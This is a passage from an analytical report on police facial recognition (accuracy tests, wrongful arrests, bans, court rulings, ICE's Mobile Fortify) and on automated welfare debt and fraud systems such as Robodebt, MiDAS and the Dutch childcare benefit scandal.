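British police adopted facial recognition just as quietly. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, describes how the country's first biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, heard in January 2014 that police planned to make custody photos searchable by face. His job was to oversee police use of DNA and fingerprints, but he asked the police to keep him informed. Three months later he learned that they had uploaded 12 million photos and that the search function had gone live five days earlier. A judge had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photos of people released without charge, yet forces kept most of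 them.

MacGregor's successor warned in 2017 that photos of uneven quality could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations". British police had also begun testing live facial recognition by then, first at a music festival in Leicestershire in 2015 and then in ten London trials between 2016 and 2019.

Clearview AI, an American company, marketed its product directly to police officers, who could search for a stranger's face before their chiefs, city councils or the public had heard of the company. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from social media and other websites and was offering individual officers free 30-day trials. Officers who liked the product asked their departments to buy it and recommended it to other forces. Clearview said more than 600 agencies had started using it in the previous year, though no independent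 body had tested how often it was wrong.

### Counting the users

Until 2016 nobody outside the police had a national picture of which agencies used facial recognition. Garvie and colleagues sent records requests to more than 100 law enforcement agencies, received useful replies from 90 and found 52 that used or had used it. They also added up the licensed drivers in 26 states that let police run facial recognition searches on license photos, and estimated that this covered 117 million adults, 48% of the adult population.

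That figure counts people whose photos police could search, not people police had investigated. The agencies were not a random sample, and some, including the NYPD, refused to release records. But the survey is good evidence that few buyers had asked for proof of accuracy. Only two agencies had made their purchase depend on accuracy tests or thresholds. One supplier, FaceFirst, advertised 95% accuracy but disclaimed liability for falling short of it in its contract with a San Diego agency. Four of the 52 agencies had a public policy on using facial recognition, and only one had a legislature's approval for its policy.

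### What NIST measured in 2019

The Georgetown researchers had asked for independent tests of whether error rates differed by race, and NIST published such a study in December 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. The photos were mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings. The team knew who was in each photo, so it could count both kinds of error.

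In one-to-one comparisons, where the software checks whether two photos show the same person, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white ones. Women generally had more false positives than men. The rate of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

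Police searches compare one photo with many, and in these searches the results depended more on the product. Black women had higher false positive rates, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. Several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual problem with East Asian faces. This supports, but doesn't prove, the Georgetown explanation that software does best on the kinds of faces in its training photos. Because results vary by product, a force needs test results for the exact one it uses.

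### From the laboratory to the street

NIST's tests are good evidence of which algorithms are better and how they compare across groups on the same photos. But NIST did not use surveillance video or pictures from social media, which detectives often have to rely on. Its results should apply best to a jail like the one in Pinellas, where the photos are similar to those NIST used, and worst to streets like those in Ybor City. Police may also run older software than NIST tested. One state official told GAO that his state had updated its system once in seven years.

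The tests also leave out the officer who chooses from the list of candidates. Garvie and colleagues cite a study in which people without special training made the wrong decision about a match half the time, and they found only eight systems where specialists narrowed the candidates. Even when the algorithm is accurate, an officer can pick the wrong face. Wrongful arrests that followed face searches became public from 2020.

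To measure accuracy in police work, agencies would have to follow each search to its outcome, and the FBI's figures show they were far from doing so. Between 2011 and 2015 its face unit requested 36,420 searches of state licence and mugshot databases, and 210 produced a likely candidate. The published figures do not show how many of the 210 were the right person.

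## Bans, court cases and new rollouts of facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. It was the first such ban by an American city and appears to be the first broad, binding restriction on police use of the technology. The ban had little effect on the police, who had tried a face search system some years earlier and said they no longer used one.

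Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city use of facial recognition in the summer of 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Three months later Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that also applied to private businesses in places open to the public. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, wrote in 2026 that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police use.

A city can ban facial recognition only for its own staff, and other agencies still had the software. In 2024 the San Francisco police acknowledged that, since the city's ban, officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches for them.

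### Suppliers stop selling, for a time

Three large technology companies withdrew from facial recognition sales to police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product, which it later made indefinite. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a national law on facial recognition.

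None of the three was a major supplier to the police. Detroit had bought its software from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, and other forces used software from NEC, a Japanese firm, or Clearview AI. These companies kept selling. IBM later changed its mind, and in 2023 it won a contract to build a fingerprint and face matching system for the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

### Virginia and New Orleans change course

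In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition unless a state law specifically authorised it, and the next year it passed such a law. Police there argued that they were losing leads because of the ban. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022 for investigating violent crime. Homicides were rising, the police department had lost many of its officers, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to let detectives use the technology again.

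This was a familiar kind of operational pressure, and neither place had new evidence that face searches would solve more murders. Of the first 15 searches in New Orleans under the new rule, nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Officers were also receiving live alerts on their phones from a private camera network, although the 2022 ordinance did not allow this. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025.

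Virginia allows police to use only facial recognition software that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST evaluation, with little difference between demographic groups. This rule excludes the worst products, but the evaluation doesn't measure how often a detective searching with a blurred still will get the wrong name.

In 2019, California banned facial recognition on police body cameras for three years. The ban expired at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it.

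### How a "lead only" rule failed Robert Williams

Many police forces that use face searches have a rule that a match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, was arrested in January 2020 even though the police had that warning in writing. It happened like this:

1. In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security contractor for the shop watched the camera footage and gave the police a copy.
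2. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched the state's face database with a dim still of the thief, who was wearing a cap and looking down. The software ranked an expired driving licence photo of Williams ninth, and the examiner chose it.
3. She sent Detroit a report with a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead only and not grounds for arrest.
4. In July a detective put the licence photo in a line-up of six pictures and showed it to the security contractor. She had never seen the thief, only the same footage. She picked Williams.
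5. The detective used her choice to get an arrest warrant.
6. Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face and told them it was not him. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

The detective had both a match and a witness, which technically satisfied the rule, but the witness's choice was not independent of the match. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the still, and anyone who compared six photos with that still was likely to pick him for the same reason. Nobody checked where Williams had been that evening, although that would have provided independent evidence.

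Between the search and the arrest, Detroit adopted its first policy on facial recognition, which also allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead. In February 2023, Detroit officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match. They held her for 11 hours.

### The 2024 settlement

The ACLU sued Detroit for Williams in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that went well beyond "lead only":

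- Officers may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up, without independent evidence linking the person to the crime.
- The department must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must review every case since 2017 in which officers used a face search to get an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

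Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. These figures come from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, which attributes part of the fall to the settlement. The settlement cannot have caused all of it, since the number was already dropping, and Woodruff's lawsuit probably contributed too. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and one produced a lead.

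Detroit has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022 because it can use the Michigan State Police's system for free. The settlement limits what a detective may do with a match, so it applies no matter who owns the software.

By 2026 Yu and Wessler had listed 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. In at least seven of the cases, a witness had picked the person from a line-up held after the match. Some of the errors were obvious. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

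The fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, was a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. No city ban would have applied to that person. Maryland detectives thought the two women looked alike and got warrants without telling the court about the search. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021.

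Fourteen is an undercount, because police do not have to tell every defendant that a face search led to them. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run.

### *Bridges* and the rules on who and where

The first British court challenge to facial recognition concerned its live use by South Wales Police, which began in 2017. The force's cameras had scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. In a later judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that South Wales Police's policies left too much to individual officers. One watchlist category was simply people about whom the police wanted intelligence, and no document set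 criteria for where the cameras could go.

The appeal judges also found that the force had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. This part of the ruling came close to requiring police to validate the software, though only for bias.

However, the court thought the effect on Bridges himself was negligible, and it did not object to live facial recognition in principle. The force could therefore resume using it once it had better rules and evidence on bias, and it did. Computer Weekly quotes a senior officer as saying that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years.

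### What the tests and the police figures show

In the first independent evaluation of London's live facial recognition system, University of Essex researchers observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials and reported in July 2019 that they could verify only eight of 42 matches. The Met put the system into regular use six months later.

The software then improved a great deal. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the system that the Met and South Wales Police used. The laboratory mixed volunteers whose faces were on a watchlist into ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 0.6 the system recognised 89% of the volunteers, and its errors did not differ significantly by race or sex. At lower thresholds it produced more false positives for Black people. The Met says it never goes below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

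In the year to September 2025, the Met's 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The force counted ten false alerts, so about 99.5% of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value), even though fewer than one passer-by in a thousand set off a correct alert. If watchlists held about 17,000 faces, as in January 2026, ten false alerts among three million passers-by amount to one error in about five billion comparisons.

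The next table compares arrests with faces scanned in several places. The figures for the Metropolitan Police's first four deployments of 2026 come from its log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Faces per arrest is the number of faces scanned divided by the number of arrests.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | 10 |
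| Westminster (Met), 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | about 6,800 | not given |
| Croydon fixed cameras (Met), October 2025 to March 2026 | almost 500,000 | 173 | about 2,900 | 1 |
| Met, first four deployments of 2026 | about 61,000 | 15 | about 4,100 | 0 |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 | not given |
| Railway police trial, London | over 500,000 | 0 | no arrests | 1 |

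The counts are of faces, not people, so a commuter who passes the camera twice probably counts twice. Statewatch's *England*, an article by a civil liberties group, gives a much lower arrest rate for London, with 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. The figure of 44 cannot be right, because the Met made a third of those arrests in its first four deployments, over three days, and its running total of arrests rose from more than 1,700 in January to more than 2,100 in April. About 400 arrests from 1.7 million scans would be one in 4,250, which fits the other London figures.

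Statewatch's Essex figure is also second-hand, but the gap between Essex and London is wide enough that some error would not close it. The railway trial cost £320,000 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*) and scanned about as many faces as the Croydon cameras. The difference in results probably comes from the watchlists and the choice of place, so Croydon is a poor guide to what a force will get elsewhere.

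### The police case

The case for live facial recognition is stronger than for any other technology discussed so far except DNA typing. Rowley, the Met's commissioner, made that case after the High Court ruling of April 2026. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the system had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, and more than 100 were of sex offenders. In 2025 there were 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The Met also says that 80% of Londoners support its use of the technology.

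These are useful results of a kind that ShotSpotter's supporters could not show. The people on the watchlist were already wanted, and the police had not found them by other means. During the Croydon pilot, officers made an arrest every 35 minutes of operation. Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that one of those arrested had been wanted for more than 20 years.

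Nobody has published how many of the 2,100 the police would have caught anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved with a list of addresses. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but that comparison has no control area. The log also cannot include wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

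Of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, eight were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Four of the ten were not stopped, and officers spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Ten cases is a very small sample, but if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 80 times. The software may be slightly biased at the Met's setting, or Black people may be over-represented on the watchlists, which would make Black passers-by more likely to resemble someone listed even if the software treated everyone the same.

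Essex Police used different software, from Corsight. In one test it recognised 94% of the Black men on a watchlist and 86% of the white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The software was therefore more likely to miss a wanted white man, a bias that involves no false positives. The test led Essex to stop after its 77th deployment, in August 2025, by which time the cameras had scanned some two million faces. The data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had paused after identifying risks to accuracy and fairness.

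Searches of stored images have a worse record. In December 2025 the Home Office published a National Physical Laboratory finding that the software British police used to search custody photos was more likely to return wrong results for some demographic groups. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, but they lowered it a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches returning a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

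### Expansion and the 2026 ruling

After the riots of summer 2024, the British government promised wider use of facial recognition, and in 2025 it paid for ten vans for seven police forces. Thirteen forces were using live facial recognition by the end of that year. The government opened a consultation on a new law in December and announced 40 more vans in January 2026, before the consultation had closed. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties organisation, said the government was undermining its own consultation.

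The High Court case came from a mistake in February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought the case.

The Met replaced its policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement over the old one. Holgate and Farbey note that the force had decided on the review in March, two months before the claim, so the lawsuit was not the only cause of the change. The case continued as a challenge to the new policy, and the court dismissed it on 21 April 2026.

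The Met's policy now set out who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, the two questions raised in *Bridges*. To identify crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police command area. On the data alone, that makes between a quarter and a half of all hexagons eligible, including some in quiet command areas. The court refused to rely on the claimants' expert report on how much of London the policy covered, because the question was whether clear rules limited officers' choices.

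The ruling was also narrow because the claimants did not argue that the scanning was unnecessary or disproportionate, and said little about discrimination. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the issue speculative. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the policy's legality rests on an incomplete analysis. Thompson intends to appeal.

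In May the Met used facial recognition at a protest for the first time. In June it announced plans for fixed cameras in the West End, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that those on Oxford Street were due to start in December. In November the force gave 100 officers handheld devices that scan a face on the spot, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Parliament has not yet passed a law on these uses, though the government has promised one, with a single regulator.

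The existing regulator had audited five police forces by September 2026 and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents got face search on their phones much faster than British police did. President Trump ordered a large increase in immigration enforcement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration was aiming for a million deportations a year, according to Michigan Public (2025). On 20 May 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a face search app that CBP, the border agency, had developed with software from NEC.

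An agent photographs someone with the phone. The app sends the photo to a CBP service built to check travellers' identities, which compares it with government photos. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search a fingerprint database. A match can return a name, a date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship or immigration status. The person cannot refuse, and the government keeps the photo for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen.

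DHS, which runs ICE and CBP, requires a preliminary privacy review for systems like this app. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* quotes the result. The agencies' privacy officers found that the app needed a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice about its records, but then decided that existing documents were enough. Instead of publishing a new assessment, ICE relied on one from 2019 about people it was already investigating or trying to deport, although the app scans whoever an agent happens to meet.

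A 2023 DHS directive bars officers from using a face match as the only basis for enforcement, the same limit as Detroit's "lead only" rule. The privacy group EPIC (2025), writing with more than 20 other organisations, said that ICE agents could apparently treat a match as proof of immigration status despite contrary evidence, and asked whether the directive was still in force.

The government's own record shows that the app was deployed before anyone had finished validating it. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, its entry in the department's AI inventory for 2025, classes the app as deployed and high-impact, the federal label for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. But the entry lists pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". Independent review, the impact assessment, monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeal process were also unfinished, though agencies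 had until April 2026 to put such safeguards in place. ICE added that it had not itself tested the matching software, because CBP owned it.

DHS reasonably explains that agents want the app because they often have to identify people in the street with little information and several separate databases to search. A quick answer could also clear someone agents would otherwise detain. But the department has not published how often the app is correct, and the app has made mistakes. In 2025, a group of senators asked ICE to stop using it, but ICE did not.

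In June 2026 the news site 404 Media published DHS's plan for a second app, for local police who enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, wrote that more than a thousand agencies might get it. The privacy document lists a launch date of 24 September 2025. ICE's privacy office approved the document a day after that date and again relied on existing paperwork, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

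The app compares a face with more than 250 million records. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the officer then gets either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for obtaining more information from ICE. The officer apparently sees no list of candidates, and so cannot independently judge how good the match is.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches. If the app were as accurate as the Met's cameras, with one error in five billion comparisons, a search of 250 million records would still return a wrong person in about one in 20 scans of people who are not in the database. ICE could avoid most of these errors with a stricter match threshold, but it has not said what threshold it uses.

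### Which limits lasted

Detroit's settlement has changed police behaviour more than any other American limit described here, without banning the technology. Its terms are specific enough that a lawyer can tell when an officer has broken them, and Robert Williams's side can take a breach to a judge. But the settlement required a wrongful arrest, a victim who learned that software had picked him, and lawyers willing to spend three years on the case. Most defendants have no way to find out that police used a face search, and the detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case never told the court about theirs. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law, which also protects people who will never sue.

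Most of the city bans still stand. They were easiest to keep where the police had never depended on facial recognition. Cities that dropped their bans did so when violent crime rose and the police asked to use the technology again. A council under that pressure can only keep the ban or give in. Detroit's rule lets detectives continue running facial recognition searches, so they have less reason to oppose it.

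The sales pauses hardly affected what police could buy. DHS's privacy review failed because the officials who found that the app needed an assessment could also waive it, and nobody outside the department could overrule them in time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created to examine such programmes, had by then lost most of its members.

*Bridges* required British police to write down whom they could look for and where. The Met won the 2026 case because of its written rules, which also helped to justify the expansion, but it can rewrite those rules itself. Detroit cannot yet rewrite its settlement on its own, but the court's power to enforce that agreement ends in June 2028.

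## Automated debt and fraud decisions in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

Detroit's settlement requires detectives to find independent evidence before acting on a face match. By contrast, benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan stopped having officials look for evidence in the 2010s, years before AI agents were available, to save staff time. Their software automatically issued thousands of debts and fraud findings, and people had to prove them wrong. The Dutch tax authority kept its officials but used a program to choose whom they investigated.

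### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported a yearly total to the tax office. For years the department compared the two figures and sent the worst mismatches, about 20,000 a year, to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the mismatch, got pay details from the employer.

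The department's records contained 866,857 mismatches for the three years to June 2013 alone. At 20,000 a year, the officers would have needed 43 years to get through them. In 2015 the department began a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt, which went online in 2016. barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, reprints the official account of it in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*:

1. The computer found a mismatch between the yearly pay and the reported earnings.
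2. A letter told the person to go online and explain it. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter.
3. If the person did not reply, or had no payslips, the computer spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
4. Wherever the averaged pay was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the computer recorded an overpayment. It added these up, usually with a 10% penalty.
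5. The department took the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she receives A$500 in benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The computer divides A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the rules let her earn A$100 freely and then cut the benefit by 50 cents per dollar, she appears to have been overpaid by:

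(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned A$26,000 that year, the system runs the same calculation.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people tend to claim unemployment benefit because their income has stopped or become irregular. The department had used averaging before, though seldom, and usually after the person agreed that the result matched their pay.

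### The results the department already had

Human Services tested averaging before it launched the scheme. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount an officer had worked out by hand, according to a government summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but after that result nobody should have treated an average as proof of a debt.

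In mid-2015 the department tried the process on 2,600 people, and about 60% never responded. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's conclusion that about 60% of cases at full scale would therefore end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the trial for the head of the department, but the brief never got past the draft stage.

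The pressure came from the budget. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. The government also assumed that the remaining files would contain overpayments as frequent and as large as those already found. This was a weak assumption, because officers had already reviewed the largest mismatches from those years and had probably recovered most of the money.

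Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for the minister in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials produced a version for the cabinet's budget committee that left out averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015. New legislation would have had to retroactively change what people had been entitled to years earlier, and Parliament might well have refused to pass it.

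In September 2016 the department expanded from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as officers had reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. It defended itself by saying about 80% of its letters led to a debt. But if a letter went to an old address and nobody answered, the resulting debt counted towards the 80%. Like SoundThinking's 97% for gunshot alerts, this percentage counted results as correct when nobody had contradicted them.

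### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt moved that burden to recipients, a lawyer told LSJ, a legal magazine. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department now wanted evidence from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss they had been on benefits.

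The department said it used averaging only as a last resort, when people had failed to give better information. But a failure to reply was not evidence of a debt, since the person might have moved house. The department also had legal powers to get the records from employers, powers that most recipients lacked.

### Why the scheme survived until 2019

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether averaging was lawful. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the advice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information it had. Ministers quoted the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

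On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor sitting on the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It adjusted that debt and kept using averaging, as it did after similar rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the next person to challenge a debt had no way of knowing about them. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised.

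Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, brought them for Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it had also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone on 19 November and then settled Amato's case. The court's declaration in her favour was the first binding ruling that the department could not confine to one person's debt. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

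By then the government had raised about A$1.73 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report by an Australian Senate committee. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the cabinet and the Ombudsman.

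Robodebt also cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion and got about A$406 million, while setting up, running and unwinding the scheme cost A$971 million. Part of that cost was for the large numbers of temporary staff the department had to bring in to deal with the many recipients who could not use the website.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan had made much the same mistake two years earlier, in October 2013, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a new computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases by itself. The state wanted more efficiency, less fraud and more revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency reportedly shed about a third of its staff around that time.

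MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two differed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire with a deadline of about ten days. It treated failure to reply, and some of the possible replies, as proof of deliberate fraud. According to claimants' lawsuits, it also spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, so that somebody who had worked only part of the quarter appeared to have hidden earnings. Fraud means lying on purpose, and even a real mismatch cannot prove that.

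The agency also ran MiDAS on old claims, some from as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. People who had long since found work were unlikely to check their unemployment accounts. The state could take their wages and tax refunds and add heavy penalties.

The automatic decisions stopped in August 2015. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). This appears to be the first independent measure of how often any of these three systems was wrong, and the first adverse finding by an official body. Appeals probably overstate the error rate, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal.

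The state's own review covered cases whether or not anyone had appealed them. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the first results showed a 93% error rate. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), the completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. The article gives a reversal rate of 85%, which applies to the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone. The state reversed 44% of the other 22,589 cases, which staff had handled to some extent.

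About 15% of the fraud findings made without staff were therefore correct, compared with 56% of those made with staff. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and some people whose fraud findings the state reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake. Even so, the gap is some of the best evidence available of how much human review helped. That help was limited, since staff who worked from computer-generated accusations were still wrong almost half the time.

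Repayment was slow. The state announced $20.8 million in refunds in August 2017. Claimants had also sued for damages in 2015, in a case called *Bauserman*. The state fought the suit until it lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022, and agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. Only people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim.

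### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a program to score each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. The program weighed a few dozen indicators, including whether the parent had a second nationality. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the program learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. If officials had checked some groups more closely in the past, the examples would contain more of those groups' mistakes, and the program would keep selecting those groups for checks.

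Parents could also be put on a separate blacklist of about 250,000 suspected fraudsters. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody ever came off it. Being on the list raised a parent's risk score.

A high score led to an investigation, but officials made the decisions that ruined people. They demanded back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid share of the fees, a practice the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The program's scores, however, determined who would face these demands. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this use of nationality, and DutchNews (2021) reports the researchers' finding that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights beforehand. The Dutch case shows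 that a human decision at the end of a process may not make up for a bad selection at the start.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, noticed the pattern first. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they found. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the processing of second nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair that December, and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he stayed on as prime minister.

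### How each system ended

| System | Official warnings before it ended | What ended it | People accused or charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings from 2016, which the department did not apply to other cases | Two Federal Court cases, 2019 | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | None found; the auditor reported six months afterwards | The agency, in the year claimants sued | 49,910, including some correct findings |
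| Dutch risk selection by nationality | Data protection investigation | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Tens of thousands of parents |

Lawsuits were probably the main reason Michigan's system was stopped, and they came before the audit that often gets the credit. The audit still helped by giving claimants a number that the agency had not produced. In all three places, individual appeals did little to stop the systems. An agency that loses an appeal can cancel that debt and keep sending letters. Cancelling the debt also removes the person best placed to take the question further. Australia's Robodebt ended only when lawyers had a second client ready to continue the challenge.

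### What had changed by 2026

Australia no longer matches pay data as it did under Robodebt. Employers now report wages each time they pay them, which removes much of the reason for averaging income. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Some would require budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. In others, the commission asked the government only to consider creating a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

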